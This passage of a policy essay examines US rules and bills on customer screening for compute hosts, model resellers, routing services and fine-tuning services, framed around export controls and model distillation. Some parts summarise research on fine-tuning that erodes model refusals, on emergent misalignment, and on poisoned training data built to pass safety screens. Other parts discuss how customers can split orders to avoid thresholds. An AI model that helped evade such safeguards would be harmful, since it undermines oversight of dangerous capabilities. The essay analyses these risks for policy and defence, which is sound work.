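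The threshold needs constant revision because better training methods let a developer do more with the same chips, so Egan and Heim called for a "dynamic" threshold. They admitted that the scheme would not deal with every risk from AI.

### The proposed rule of January 2024

The idea of checking cloud customers' identities is a little older than its use for AI. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers. President Biden's executive order on AI, in October 2023, added a duty to report foreigners who used American servers to train powerful models. Commerce combined the two requirements in a rule it proposed in January 2024.

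Customer identification was the largest part. Every American company that rents out computing power would have needed a written procedure for establishing whether its customers, or their beneficial owners, were foreign. It would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email, telephone number, means of payment and IP addresses, and then verify the customer's identity. As in the bank rule, anyone who owned at least 25 percent of a customer counted as a beneficial owner. The requirement had no minimum size and covered free trials. A student in Lagos renting one small server for a website would have gone through the same check as a company renting ten thousand chips, which is nearly the opposite of what Egan and Heim intended.

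American providers would have had to ensure that their foreign resellers had their own procedures for identifying customers, give Commerce a copy of those procedures on request, and end the relationship within 30 days if a reseller did not follow them. A provider could therefore have been responsible for checks on people it never dealt with.

Providers had a separate duty to report large training runs. A provider had 15 days to tell Commerce once it knew that a foreign customer's order could allow the customer to train a large model useful for cyberattacks. Commerce was to define which models counted, and until it did, Biden's order set a threshold that only a cluster of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips could reach. The duty depended on what the provider knew, and a provider that sees only how many chips a customer rents and for how long might honestly know very little about what the customer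 is training.

Commerce could exempt a provider from the identification duty, but not from the training reports, if it was satisfied with the provider's programme to detect and deter abuse. The proposal also let Commerce prohibit or restrict accounts from particular countries or held by particular foreigners.

Commerce appears never to have made the rule final. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the training reports, but the identification duty was based on an order Trump himself had issued in 2021. A later bill is further evidence that neither requirement came into force. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, introduced that June, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. Its sponsors said companies needed "legal clarity" before they could report, which they probably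 wouldn't need if they already had a duty to report.

### The November 2026 rule

Commerce returned to the subject in November 2026 with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) came into force on 19 November, and comments are due by 19 January 2027. The bureau runs US export controls, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.)

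Under the rule, anyone who sends advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad needs a licence if they know it will supply "significant" computing power to a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Commerce will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

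The licence covers the chips, not their rental. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), Commerce's old opinions that remote use is not an export also cover rented computing power. The rule leaves most of that position in place, so Commerce has instead made the legality of a chip shipment depend on whom the data centre will serve.

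The same approach applies to a data centre that later changes its customers. If it received its chips lawfully and then starts to supply significant power to a Chinese company, that change of use requires a licence. A data centre that was already serving such a company before the rule came out has 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", which mainly threaten its supply of new chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of Commerce's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements contestable.

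Johnson reports that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice and comment. That act exempts export controls from most ordinary rulemaking procedures, so Commerce is less open to legal challenge for skipping this step than FinCEN was with its border reports.

### How much is significant

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

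A cluster of 760 chips is tiny compared with the 100,000-chip cluster in Biden's order, but it is enough to train a serious model. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A customer with 760 chips could do that much work in about five months.

As Morrison Foerster describes it, the threshold measures capacity rather than time. A customer that rents 800 H100s for a weekend exceeds it, while one that rents 700 for a year does not, even though the latter gets more than twice the computing that DeepSeek used for V3. A limit on chip-hours would track training more closely, but a host would have to add up each customer's use over months and might discover only halfway through a contract that it needed a licence.

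Data centres count together if they are "linked", meaning they share resources and balance work as a single system. How to count several customers at one site is less clear. The rule's summary refers to power supplied to "companies", while its description of the licence refers to "an entity". If the limit applied to each customer separately, a data centre could serve ten Chinese companies with 700 chips each. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the capacity they sell to Chinese-owned customers from the rest.

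Commerce exempted commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses the next video on a social media site, because it thinks they pose less of a threat. The exemption depends on what a customer uses the chips for, which is especially hard for a host to see. ByteDance, for example, recommends videos on its apps and also trains language models, and both jobs can use the same kind of chip. A host could look for differences in traffic but would mostly have to trust what the customer told it.

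### Finding the parent company

Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including checking whether anyone in an embargoed country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls them. These checks are broader than the licence requirement. For example, a data centre should discover that a Chinese investor owns 30 percent of a Singapore company, but that stake alone doesn't seem to trigger a licence requirement if the company has its headquarters in Singapore and no parent elsewhere.

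A host would normally start with the customer's registration documents, trace its corporate shareholders up to the top company, and then check where that company is actually run from. The bank rule is similar, except that a bank looks for people rather than a headquarters. A Singapore firm wholly owned by one Chinese citizen might therefore pass the host's check, as it would pass Anthropic's ownership test, although the host would have identified the owner in the process.

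The licence requirement depends on "knowledge", but a host can't protect itself by avoiding questions. US export regulations have long defined knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and they allow officials to infer it when a company deliberately ignores the facts. Commerce's general guidance lists red flags that require a seller to ask more questions, such as a customer refusing to say what the goods are for or ordering something that doesn't fit its line of business. A three-month-old furniture importer that wants to rent 1,000 AI chips would raise at least the second of these.

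Several companies may share responsibility for one licence. If a data centre takes on a Chinese customer after installing its chips, the rule puts the duty to apply on its "owner, operator", or another party making the transfer. The rule doesn't rank these parties, as FinCEN's does for house sales, so the owner can assume that the operator has applied, or the reverse. But if neither has, Commerce has more than one company to penalise.

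### Five more countries

The rule also requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Commerce considers the risk of chips being diverted from these countries higher than normal. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the shipment. An American cloud company can therefore keep supplying its data centres in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one.

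Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that Commerce has not published its evidence about each country, or shown that new licences would work better than enforcing the old ones. Both objections seem fair. The article notes that the rule appeared during an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of breaking the existing controls. According to Johnson, Megaspeed reportedly made $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips, and some of the chips may have gone to China, which would already have been illegal under existing law.

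### A subsidiary in Malaysia

Suppose a software company in Kuala Lumpur, whose parent is based in Hangzhou, China, wants 1,000 H100s to train a model. It goes to a local cloud firm, which has no chips of its own and leases them from a Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor.

The data centre may need a licence before the chips arrive, because Malaysia is one of the five countries and the American exemption doesn't apply. The licence application is an early chance to ask who will use the chips.

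The rental needs its own licence because the software company, though registered in Malaysia, has its ultimate parent in China, and because 1,000 H100s have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 15.8 million. The local cloud firm's involvement does not change this, since the rule covers indirect as well as direct access.

The data centre knows much less when it deals with a cloud firm, because the contract and invoices name only that firm. To find the parent, the data centre has to ask the cloud firm for its customer's name, then trace the customer's owners through Malaysia and perhaps a holding company in Singapore. The cloud firm can lie and name a genuine Malaysian company instead. The data centre might still notice that the cloud firm has six employees and has never rented more than 20 chips before, or that someone in Hong Kong is paying its bills. If the data centre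 notices these signs and doesn't ask about them, Commerce can treat it as having known.

Small changes to the order can change the answer:

| What the company rents | Combined TPP | Licence for remote access? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s in Johor | 15.8 million | Yes |
| 500 in each of two linked data centres | 15.8 million | Yes |
| 500 in each of two unconnected data centres | 7.9 million at each | Probably not |
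| 1,000 in Johor, to recommend products on a shopping site | 15.8 million | No, if the system qualifies as a commercial recommender |
| 1,000 in Virginia, from an American host | 15.8 million | Apparently not |

The last row is the strangest, because the Chinese-owned company could apparently rent chips in Virginia that it can't freely rent in Malaysia. The rule's summary describes restrictions on chips going to "overseas data centers", and a chip that an American host installs in Virginia never leaves the country. The difference has some justification, since the US government can subpoena a host in Virginia or order it to cut off the customer. But it can do that only if it learns about the customer, and the American host has no general duty to report its customers.

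### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on 12 January 2026, would cover the servers in Virginia. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, it would let Commerce regulate foreigners' access, through the internet or the cloud, to anything already subject to export controls. Commerce could then control the rental directly instead of through a shipment of chips.

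The bill grants a power and would leave Commerce to decide the details of any screening duty. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says that putting the bill into practice would probably require KYC-style checks. A host would probably have no other way to tell which customers needed a licence.

There is no sign that the Senate has passed the Remote Access Security Act. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists two Republicans, David McCormick and Tom Cotton, and two Democrats, Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, as sponsors of the Senate version. The Act may still become law as part of a larger bill. In December 2026 Senator Jim Banks said the annual defence bill contained export-control legislation from several senators, including McCormick and Cotton, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law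 now* (2026). The remarks reported there do not name the Remote Access Security Act, so it is unclear whether the defence bill includes it.

### Objections to relying on hosts

A customer can split its order between two hosts, as in the third row of the table. Neither host would then see more than 500 chips or have any way of knowing about the other. The usual reply is that splitting an order defeats much of its purpose, because chips training one large model have to exchange results constantly, and ordinary connections between distant sites slow the work down. If the customer pays for fast connections and runs the sites as one system, the sites probably count as linked.

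This reply works for the largest training runs but is weak for nearly everything else. A customer can run copies of a finished model at as many separate sites as it likes, because each copy answers requests independently. Training an existing model further on answers copied from Claude may take few enough chips to stay under the threshold at a single site. Regulators could catch more customers who split their orders between hosts if hosts reported every customer above, say, a quarter of the threshold, and someone compared the lists. The comparison would have to group customers by parent company, since a buyer could use a different subsidiary for each order.

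Another objection is that a check that binds only American companies sends customers to the many foreign hosts. This was a serious problem for the 2024 proposal, which covered American providers and their resellers. The 2026 rule largely avoids it because US export law can apply to an advanced chip anywhere in the world. Morrison Foerster adds that the usual exception for foreign products with only a small share of American content does not apply here. The rule covers a Malaysian host with Nvidia chips even if the host has no other connection to the United States.

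Enforcing the rule abroad is harder. Commerce says it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion, and may add the companies involved to its trade blacklist. These threats should be much more effective against a host that plans to buy the next generation of chips than against a firm set up for a single deal. Commerce also needs help from local governments. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) quotes two Singapore ministries as saying they "do not condone" using ties to Singapore to evade other countries' export controls, but that statement doesn't commit them to enforcing those controls.

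Screening could also lose business for American companies. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* argues that controls on remote access would probably restrain foreign adversaries but would also limit AI development in the United States. A host has less business at risk than a chip maker does. While chips are scarce, it can rent the capacity to someone else if it refuses a customer, and rivals that use the same American chips have to follow the same rule. The main competition comes from Chinese clouds with Chinese chips. Every customer that moves to them gives Chinese chip makers more money to improve their chips, so the loss of business could grow over time even if it is small now.

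US chip policy is also not entirely consistent. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that selling Nvidia's H200 to China increases the supply of high-end chips there. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, with more memory. If a Chinese company can get a licence to buy 1,000 of them, refusing to let it rent 1,000 in Malaysia achieves little. Rented chips are also easier to control, because a host can cut off a tenant's access, which nobody can do once the chips have been sold to a company in China. Displacement for compute hosts therefore depends heavily on chip sales policy, which the hosts don't control.

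These schemes do little about small-scale misuse. A single server with eight H100s has about 1 percent of the capacity in the 2026 threshold, but that may be enough for someone to run a downloaded model for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The 2024 proposal would have identified that person if they were foreign and rented from an American company, but not if they were American. A lower threshold would cover thousands of universities, hospitals and start-ups, and a host that had checked their documents would still not know what they were asking the model to do.

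## Clouds and resellers that sell other companies' models

A model-serving cloud runs the model, so every prompt passes through its systems, whereas a compute host rents out machines and normally can't read what its customers do on them. According to CNAS, cloud providers see nearly all of the four kinds of signal for the models they serve, while the developer may see few or none. If the cloud's customer is a reseller, the cloud can't see who the user is either.

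### Who checks Bedrock's customers

On Amazon's Bedrock, AWS opens the account, takes the payment and collects the short form that Anthropic requires. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, automated systems may then look for breaches of AWS's terms or the model developer's. If they find a possible breach, AWS may email the customer to ask about it. AWS may suspend access to one model, or to all of Bedrock, if the customer has broken the terms or doesn't reply.

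How much evidence AWS keeps depends on the model. These were the arrangements in October 2026:

| Model on Bedrock | Prompts and answers that AWS stores | Who may examine them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | Nobody |
| OpenAI's models, apart from some open-weight ones | Those that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days | Automated systems |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All of them, for up to 30 days | Automated systems, and AWS staff if a classifier flags something |

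Suspected images of child sexual abuse are an exception. AWS may store and review them whichever model is involved, and may report them to the authorities.

If someone distils Opus 4.8 through Bedrock, AWS therefore has no prompts to examine later. It knows from its billing records how much each account bought, but it couldn't go back and check whether 500 accounts had all used the same prompt template.

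Anthropic sets some of the rules on Bedrock without seeing whether customers follow them. It requires human review for Fable 5 and decides which customers may use Claude models without any data retention. AWS staff review the content and don't share it with Anthropic. Anthropic's staff would probably recognise a new jailbreak or distillation campaign sooner, since they see far more of both.

AWS also has less reason than a model's developer to look closely for distillation. CNAS points out that a cloud provider doesn't depend on any particular model staying ahead of its rivals, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer models from Chinese developers that Anthropic has accused of distillation. Contracts between clouds and developers can also leave it unclear who is responsible for stopping a distillation campaign.

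AWS's terms make the account holder responsible for what its own users type and receive. But if the account holder is a reseller with 10,000 customers, AWS can only write to the reseller or suspend it, and a suspension cuts off all 10,000.

### The privacy promise

AWS promises in *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* not to share customers' prompts with developers, but it made an exception in June 2026. To use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, customers had to agree that Anthropic would receive their prompts and the models' answers, keep them for 30 days and possibly have staff read some of them.

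Many customers were unhappy. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) quotes a German user who called the change a "deal breaker", and another who had the contract needed to share health data with AWS but lacked one with Anthropic. Chris Farris of the research firm Securosis argued that neutrality had been Bedrock's selling point, and that AWS had given security teams no warning. He also noticed that AWS told customers the data would leave AWS's security boundary, while Anthropic told them it would stay in their AWS environment.

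The models were on sale for only three days before the export-control letter forced their withdrawal. By October AWS had replaced the data-sharing arrangement. AWS's *Data retention* now labels the sharing option "legacy" and says Bedrock does not share content with developers. Customers who want Fable 5 must instead let AWS keep their data and have people review it, which provides the human review Anthropic wanted without giving Anthropic their prompts.

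AWS's privacy promise was about which company reads the prompts, so AWS could monitor its customers without breaking it. That is a good answer to any cloud provider that claims its privacy promises prevent it from screening. But Anthropic still can't compare Bedrock traffic with its own, so a campaign split between the two is harder to spot.

Some customers don't want AWS to keep their data either. AWS exempts companies in its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme from data retention until the end of 2026. After that it will retain their traffic too, though it plans to let them hold the data in their own storage, under their own encryption keys.

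### Routing services

Routing services such as OpenRouter, Eden AI and ShareAI can send each request to whichever model is cheapest or best, and switch to another provider if one fails. CNAS calls these companies "token mixers" because they also mix up the evidence.

Suppose a customer sends 9,000 hard maths problems to a routing service, which sends 3,000 each to Anthropic, Amazon and Google under its own credentials. Each company sees 3,000 problems among a much larger number of requests from the same service. Only the routing service knows that one customer sent all 9,000.

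OpenRouter offers a setting that limits a customer's requests to models whose developers permit distillation. This helps honest companies avoid breaking a contract, but the customer decides whether to turn it on. According to CNAS, routing services give model hosts no technical way to prevent distillation by customers who won't cooperate.

CNAS says that routing services have an interest in processing more requests and no formal relationship with developers to offset it. This seems to understate the developers' power, since CNAS also notes that routing services depend on continued access to American models. Anthropic could presumably make customer checks a condition of that access. But refusing access to a routing service that didn't comply would cut off many honest customers and some of Anthropic's own revenue, and the service might still be able to buy Claude from a cloud provider.

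Free software such as LiteLLM can do the same job without a company in the middle, by letting users route requests from their own machines. CNAS calls the problem of identifying these users "absolute", because the user controls all the records, but a programmer who runs LiteLLM still needs an account with Anthropic, which can check that programmer as it would any other direct customer. The check fails if the programmer buys somebody else's credentials, because the seller is then an unidentified intermediary between Anthropic and the programmer.

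A screening duty should therefore apply to selling access to models, not to writing or running routing software. A university that runs LiteLLM for its own staff is a customer, but someone who runs it and charges strangers for access is a reseller and should have to screen them.

### What blacklists and sanctions would reach

CNAS wants the Commerce Department to put foreign transfer stations on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. It would also add foreign routing services that lack adequate customer checks and that distillers have used. Because these companies can reopen under new names, it would tell American hosts to look harder at any new reseller that shares staff, servers or payment channels with a listed one.

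Under this plan, a foreign routing service could end up on the blacklist partly for lacking checks that no US law requires of OpenRouter.

CNAS expects that listing a company would bring it extra screening and a bad reputation, but the listing might not oblige American hosts to refuse the company's requests, because Commerce has not generally treated API access as an export. The sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act see a similar gap. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the announcement of the Senate version from the Office of Senator Dave McCormick, says the 2018 export law "does not explicitly address remote access".

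The June letter about Fable 5 suggests that Commerce may take a broader view when it wants to, although it withdrew the letter before any court ruled. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce had regularly sent private letters to chip exporters about particular Chinese customers. A letter telling AWS to stop serving one reseller would be much narrower than a ban on all foreigners, but AWS could still question whether answering a prompt is an export.

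The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of this doubt. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). When a programmer in Shanghai prompts a model in Virginia, that seems to fit the definition of remote access in the official summary on Congress Docket, at least if Commerce treats the model as a controlled item. The programmer would still be a foreign person even if the access came through an American reseller, which would not be one. If Commerce used the new power, AWS would have a strong reason to ask resellers about their customers.

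CNAS also proposes an order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most US sanctions. The president would declare distillation by foreign adversaries a national emergency. The government could then forbid American companies from providing AI services to a named company, or block the assets of that company and any company it owns at least half of. Under CNAS's plan, the government would first block resellers' assets and cut Chinese developers off from American AI services. It would block the developers' assets only if they kept distilling.

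Sanctions can cover services directly, so they avoid the argument about exports. CNAS presents the order as a way around the Entity List's limits, but later writes that without the Remote Access Security Act, neither could fully stop American hosts from processing requests. Its first position is more convincing, since a ban on providing services to a company would plainly cover answering its prompts. The same reasoning doesn't carry over to hosts outside American jurisdiction.

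A sanctioned reseller, or one of its customers, could also challenge the sanctions by arguing that a model's written answers are "informational materials". IEEPA doesn't let the president restrict the export of such materials, and federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020.

Neither measure appears to be in force. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation or issued a comprehensive new policy on it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) supports sanctions but warns that blocking Chinese laboratories would disrupt payments, hosting and licences, and raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on their models. Few American firms are likely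 to depend on a relay in Hong Kong, which is a point in favour of CNAS's plan to start with the resellers.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), a U.S. House bill, deals with resellers more directly than the other proposals. As introduced in April, it defines a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign entity that knowingly and intentionally supplies accounts to companies that a developer's location rules would keep out. The definition excludes services that only disguise a user's location so that people in places such as China can speak freely online.

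The government would have 180 days to identify who is distilling American models and who is supplying the accounts. A committee would vote on whether to add companies to the Entity List, and the president could impose sanctions. Commerce would set up a confidential channel for developers to report attacks. Just Security sees value in the investigation itself, because the public evidence about distillation has so far come mostly from the companies that say they are its victims.

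The bill would not require anyone to screen customers. Its definition excludes American routing services and foreign ones that don't know where their customers are, which gives foreign services a reason not to ask. Export rules for chips are stricter on this point, because officials can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

The text also handles resellers unevenly. Take a reseller in Singapore, locally owned, that knowingly sells Claude accounts to a laboratory in Beijing:

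- The initial investigation would probably not cover the reseller, because it looks for account suppliers only among "entities of concern". Those are companies with a base or parent in a country such as China, companies under the control of one, and foreigners who carry out the distillation themselves.
- Later reviews could identify the reseller and lead to a vote on the Entity List.
- The president could not use the bill's sanctions against it, because they apply only to entities of concern.
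- The public list of attackers would leave it out, because that list covers those who conducted or directed the distillation.

A Hong Kong reseller that did the same thing would face both the initial investigation and the sanctions, because the bill treats Hong Kong as part of China. CNAS found relays concentrated in both cities, so some sellers could escape the sanctions by moving.

Critics have focused on the bill's definition of distillation. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports their concern that it relies too heavily on developers' terms of service, which are private contracts that vary and can change at any time. The bill counts a breach only if the terms specifically forbid training other models on the outputs, but that is still broad enough that a graduate student in Paris who trained a small model on Claude's answers against Anthropic's terms could become an entity of concern.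 CNAS limits its definition to extraction "at scale" for a foreign adversary, which would exclude the student. The critics' proposal to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction would also improve the definition. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each company on the list, so that the government doesn't simply repeat what AI companies have told it.

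The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of H.R. 8283 43–0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*). In June the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, proposed adding it to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The House passed its defence bill 219–206 on 22 July, while the Senate was still stuck on its own version (MeriTalk). H.R. 8283 was not yet law in mid-November, when Hansen urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026).

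### The White House memorandum

The day after the committee vote, the White House science office issued NSTM-4, a memorandum signed by its director, Michael Kratsios. Just Security quotes its four commitments: the administration will share information about distillation campaigns with American AI companies, help those companies coordinate with each other, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" against the foreigners responsible. None of these commitments requires cloud providers or resellers to do anything.

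The State Department has since reportedly told diplomats to raise the matter with other governments and sent Beijing a formal message. In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). The security agencies' advisory in September also fits the promise to share information.

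Coordination between companies has been harder. Just Security reports that developers share little about distillation because they are unsure what antitrust law allows. CNAS also points to the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may disclose about their customers. The Act lets providers disclose information to protect their own "rights or property", but it is unclear whether this exception covers routine sharing across the industry. A routing service that wanted to tell Anthropic who had sent those 9,000 maths problems could therefore hesitate over the legal risk as well as the lost business.

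A newer bipartisan bill would also rely on guidance and on bringing companies together, as Johnson (2026) reported in October in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

Feldman and two co-authors argued in November that the US government already has the tools to act against resellers who sell American models in China. They are probably right about sellers who use false identities or stolen cards, but prosecutors can't use fraud law against a lawful routing service that never asks who its customers are.

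### Should resellers have to register and screen?

A new rule could require any reseller to register with a regulator if it sells model access to outsiders who write their own prompts. The reseller would then have to verify its customers, find the owners of corporate customers, and keep records linking each request to an account.

Registration would help clouds and developers enforce their rules. At present, an account with thousands of users could belong to a transfer station or a legitimate business, and the host may have to work out what those users are doing before closing it. If resellers had to register, the host could ask for a registration number and close the account if there wasn't one. A transfer station could still pretend all its traffic came from one company's programmers, but it would have to keep its volume low enough to be believable.

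Screening customers would mainly help resellers keep out barred buyers and find distillation campaigns, because a reseller like AWS can refuse an obviously dangerous prompt without knowing who sent it.

Screening would burden small resellers most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that resellers add 5 percent to the price of model access. A customer who spends $10 a month brings in 50 cents, so a $2 identity check uses up four months of income from that customer. A compliance officer who costs $100,000 a year would use up the entire margin of a reseller with $2 million of sales, but only 2 percent of the margin of one with $100 million. A strict screening duty could leave the market to a few large routing services, or to the clouds.

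Checking only customers who spend a lot would help small firms, but distillers could avoid the checks by spreading their requests over thousands of accounts, as in the campaign that Anthropic blamed on Alibaba. A reseller would also have to look for accounts that share a payment card, an internet address or a prompt template. This is cheaper than checking everyone's passport and probably more useful against this kind of campaign.

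The effect on privacy depends on what the law makes resellers keep. A reseller could record who its customers are and how much they use without breaking a promise not to log prompts. It could also give each customer a code that doesn't reveal their name, and attach it to all their requests. AWS could then block one suspicious customer without suspending the reseller's other customers, and could ask the reseller to investigate. Identity documents are a harder problem, because a five-person company may store passports badly and a leak would harm customers who had done nothing wrong. Resellers could pay a specialist to hold the documents, as Anthropic does, or ask for them only when a customer wants a restricted model or there are other suspicious signs.

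Some buyers a reseller refused would go elsewhere. Chinese laboratories can already use black-market transfer stations. An American duty to screen also would not bind a foreign routing service unless American hosts had to demand the same checks from it, much as Commerce proposed for foreign cloud resellers in 2024. CNAS offers no estimate of how much distillation passes through lawful routing services, so the benefit of screening them is uncertain. But without screening, a barred buyer can get past a developer's identity check by opening an account with a lawful American reseller.

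On balance, the case for registration is stronger than the case for checking every customer's identity. Registration is cheap, doesn't expose customers' documents and gives hosts a clear reason to close an account. Full identity checks are easier to justify for models that developers themselves restrict, because a reseller that offered them without checking its customers would undo the developer's screening.

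## Fine-tuning services and hosts of downloadable models

A reseller passes on a developer's model with its safeguards intact, but a fine-tuning service changes the model itself. The customer chooses a base model and uploads training data, usually sample prompts with the answers the customer would like, and the service trains the model on that data. A phone company might upload 10,000 complaints with a good reply to each and get back a model that answers complaints in the same style.

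Control of a fine-tuned model depends on whether its base model is closed or open-weight. If the base model is closed, the fine-tuned model's parameters stay on the developer's or cloud provider's servers and the customer uses it through an API, so the company hosting it can still block requests or withdraw the model. If the base model is open-weight, the customer can often download the fine-tuned model, and the service may then have no way to monitor or restrict its use.

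Training data are unusually good evidence of a customer's purpose because they show what the customer wants a model to do repeatedly and include ideal answers, whereas a prompt shows only a single request. The fine-tuning service is the only company in the chain that receives these data before the customer uses the altered model. It also has time to review them, because a customer can wait a day for a training job more easily than for a chatbot's reply.

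Still, the data can't show who the customer is. A criminal and a company that builds virus scanners might upload the same thousands of malware samples.

### What screening the data misses

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can partly undo this. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites experiments in which even a limited amount of harmful data substantially weakened a model's safeguards. *DataShield* (2026) cites work in which strictly benign data also weakened safeguards, so a service can't rely on scanning uploads for harmful material. It also cites studies in which common content filters, including OpenAI's moderation tool, failed to identify the examples responsible.

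Training a model on one narrow subject can also change how it behaves elsewhere. Researchers found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after they trained it on deliberately insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) later showed the same effect under a range of other conditions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that even harmless or unrelated data has produced it. A customer could therefore accidentally create a misaligned model, one that behaves in ways its makers and users don't want.

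Filtering is hard even for a developer that has all the data and knows what it is looking for. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted habits in Google's Gemini, such as confusion about the date. For two of the three habits, they found small sets of prompts where deleting the prompts didn't remove the habit, but having a different model write the answers did. They still don't know which features of the data cause the habits.

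*Follow the Gradient* (2026) had more success by measuring how each training example would change the model and comparing that with the effect of a known harmful answer. Given one example of insecure code and one of secure code, its best version would rank the insecure one as more suspicious 86.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This could help a service choose which uploads a person should review, but the service needs to know in advance which kind of harm to look for.

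Deliberate attackers are a harder problem. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data could pass a safety screen similar to those Anthropic uses and still make a small research model misaligned. The test favoured the attacker, who could practise against the screen, and Anthropic has other defences. But a real customer might also get some practice if the service lets them try again after rejecting an upload. A service also can't assume that a little bad data in a large upload is harmless, since *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that poisoned data with little effect alone can become effective alongside clean data.

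These results strengthen the case for checking the customer as well as the data. An attacker who must attach a verified identity to every upload gets fewer attempts, and if the service later finds a problem with the model, it knows which customer to ask. Verification also helps with the malware samples, because a company that makes virus scanners can show that this is its business.

Screening customers does not prevent accidents. A hospital that weakens a model's safeguards by training it on the hospital's own letters would pass any identity check, so somebody has to test the finished model. To help with this, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a technique for getting a model to report the behaviours it learned during fine-tuning. A single test score may not be enough, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* shows that models with the same score on a standard test can have different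 patterns of misbehaviour.

If the service keeps running the altered model, it can also put separate classifiers around it, as Anthropic does with Fable. These should keep working even if the training has weakened the model's own refusals. A customer who downloads the model can run it without the classifiers, which seems a good reason to check that customer more strictly. But that customer also needs the service least, since anyone with an open-weight model can train it on rented chips. A duty on fine-tuning services would therefore achieve most for closed models, which only the developer and its partners can train.

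### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. The Act doesn't specify when somebody who modifies a model also becomes a provider. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much computing as the original training.

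Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near this. Take Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is 1.6 × 10²⁴. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each parameter in use, and this model uses 22 billion parameters at a time. Suppose the phone company's 10,000 examples are 1,000 tokens each and the service goes through them three times, which makes 30 million tokens:

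6 × 22 billion × 30 million ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations

That is about 1/400,000 of the threshold. The company would need roughly 12 billion examples of that length, each used once, to reach it.

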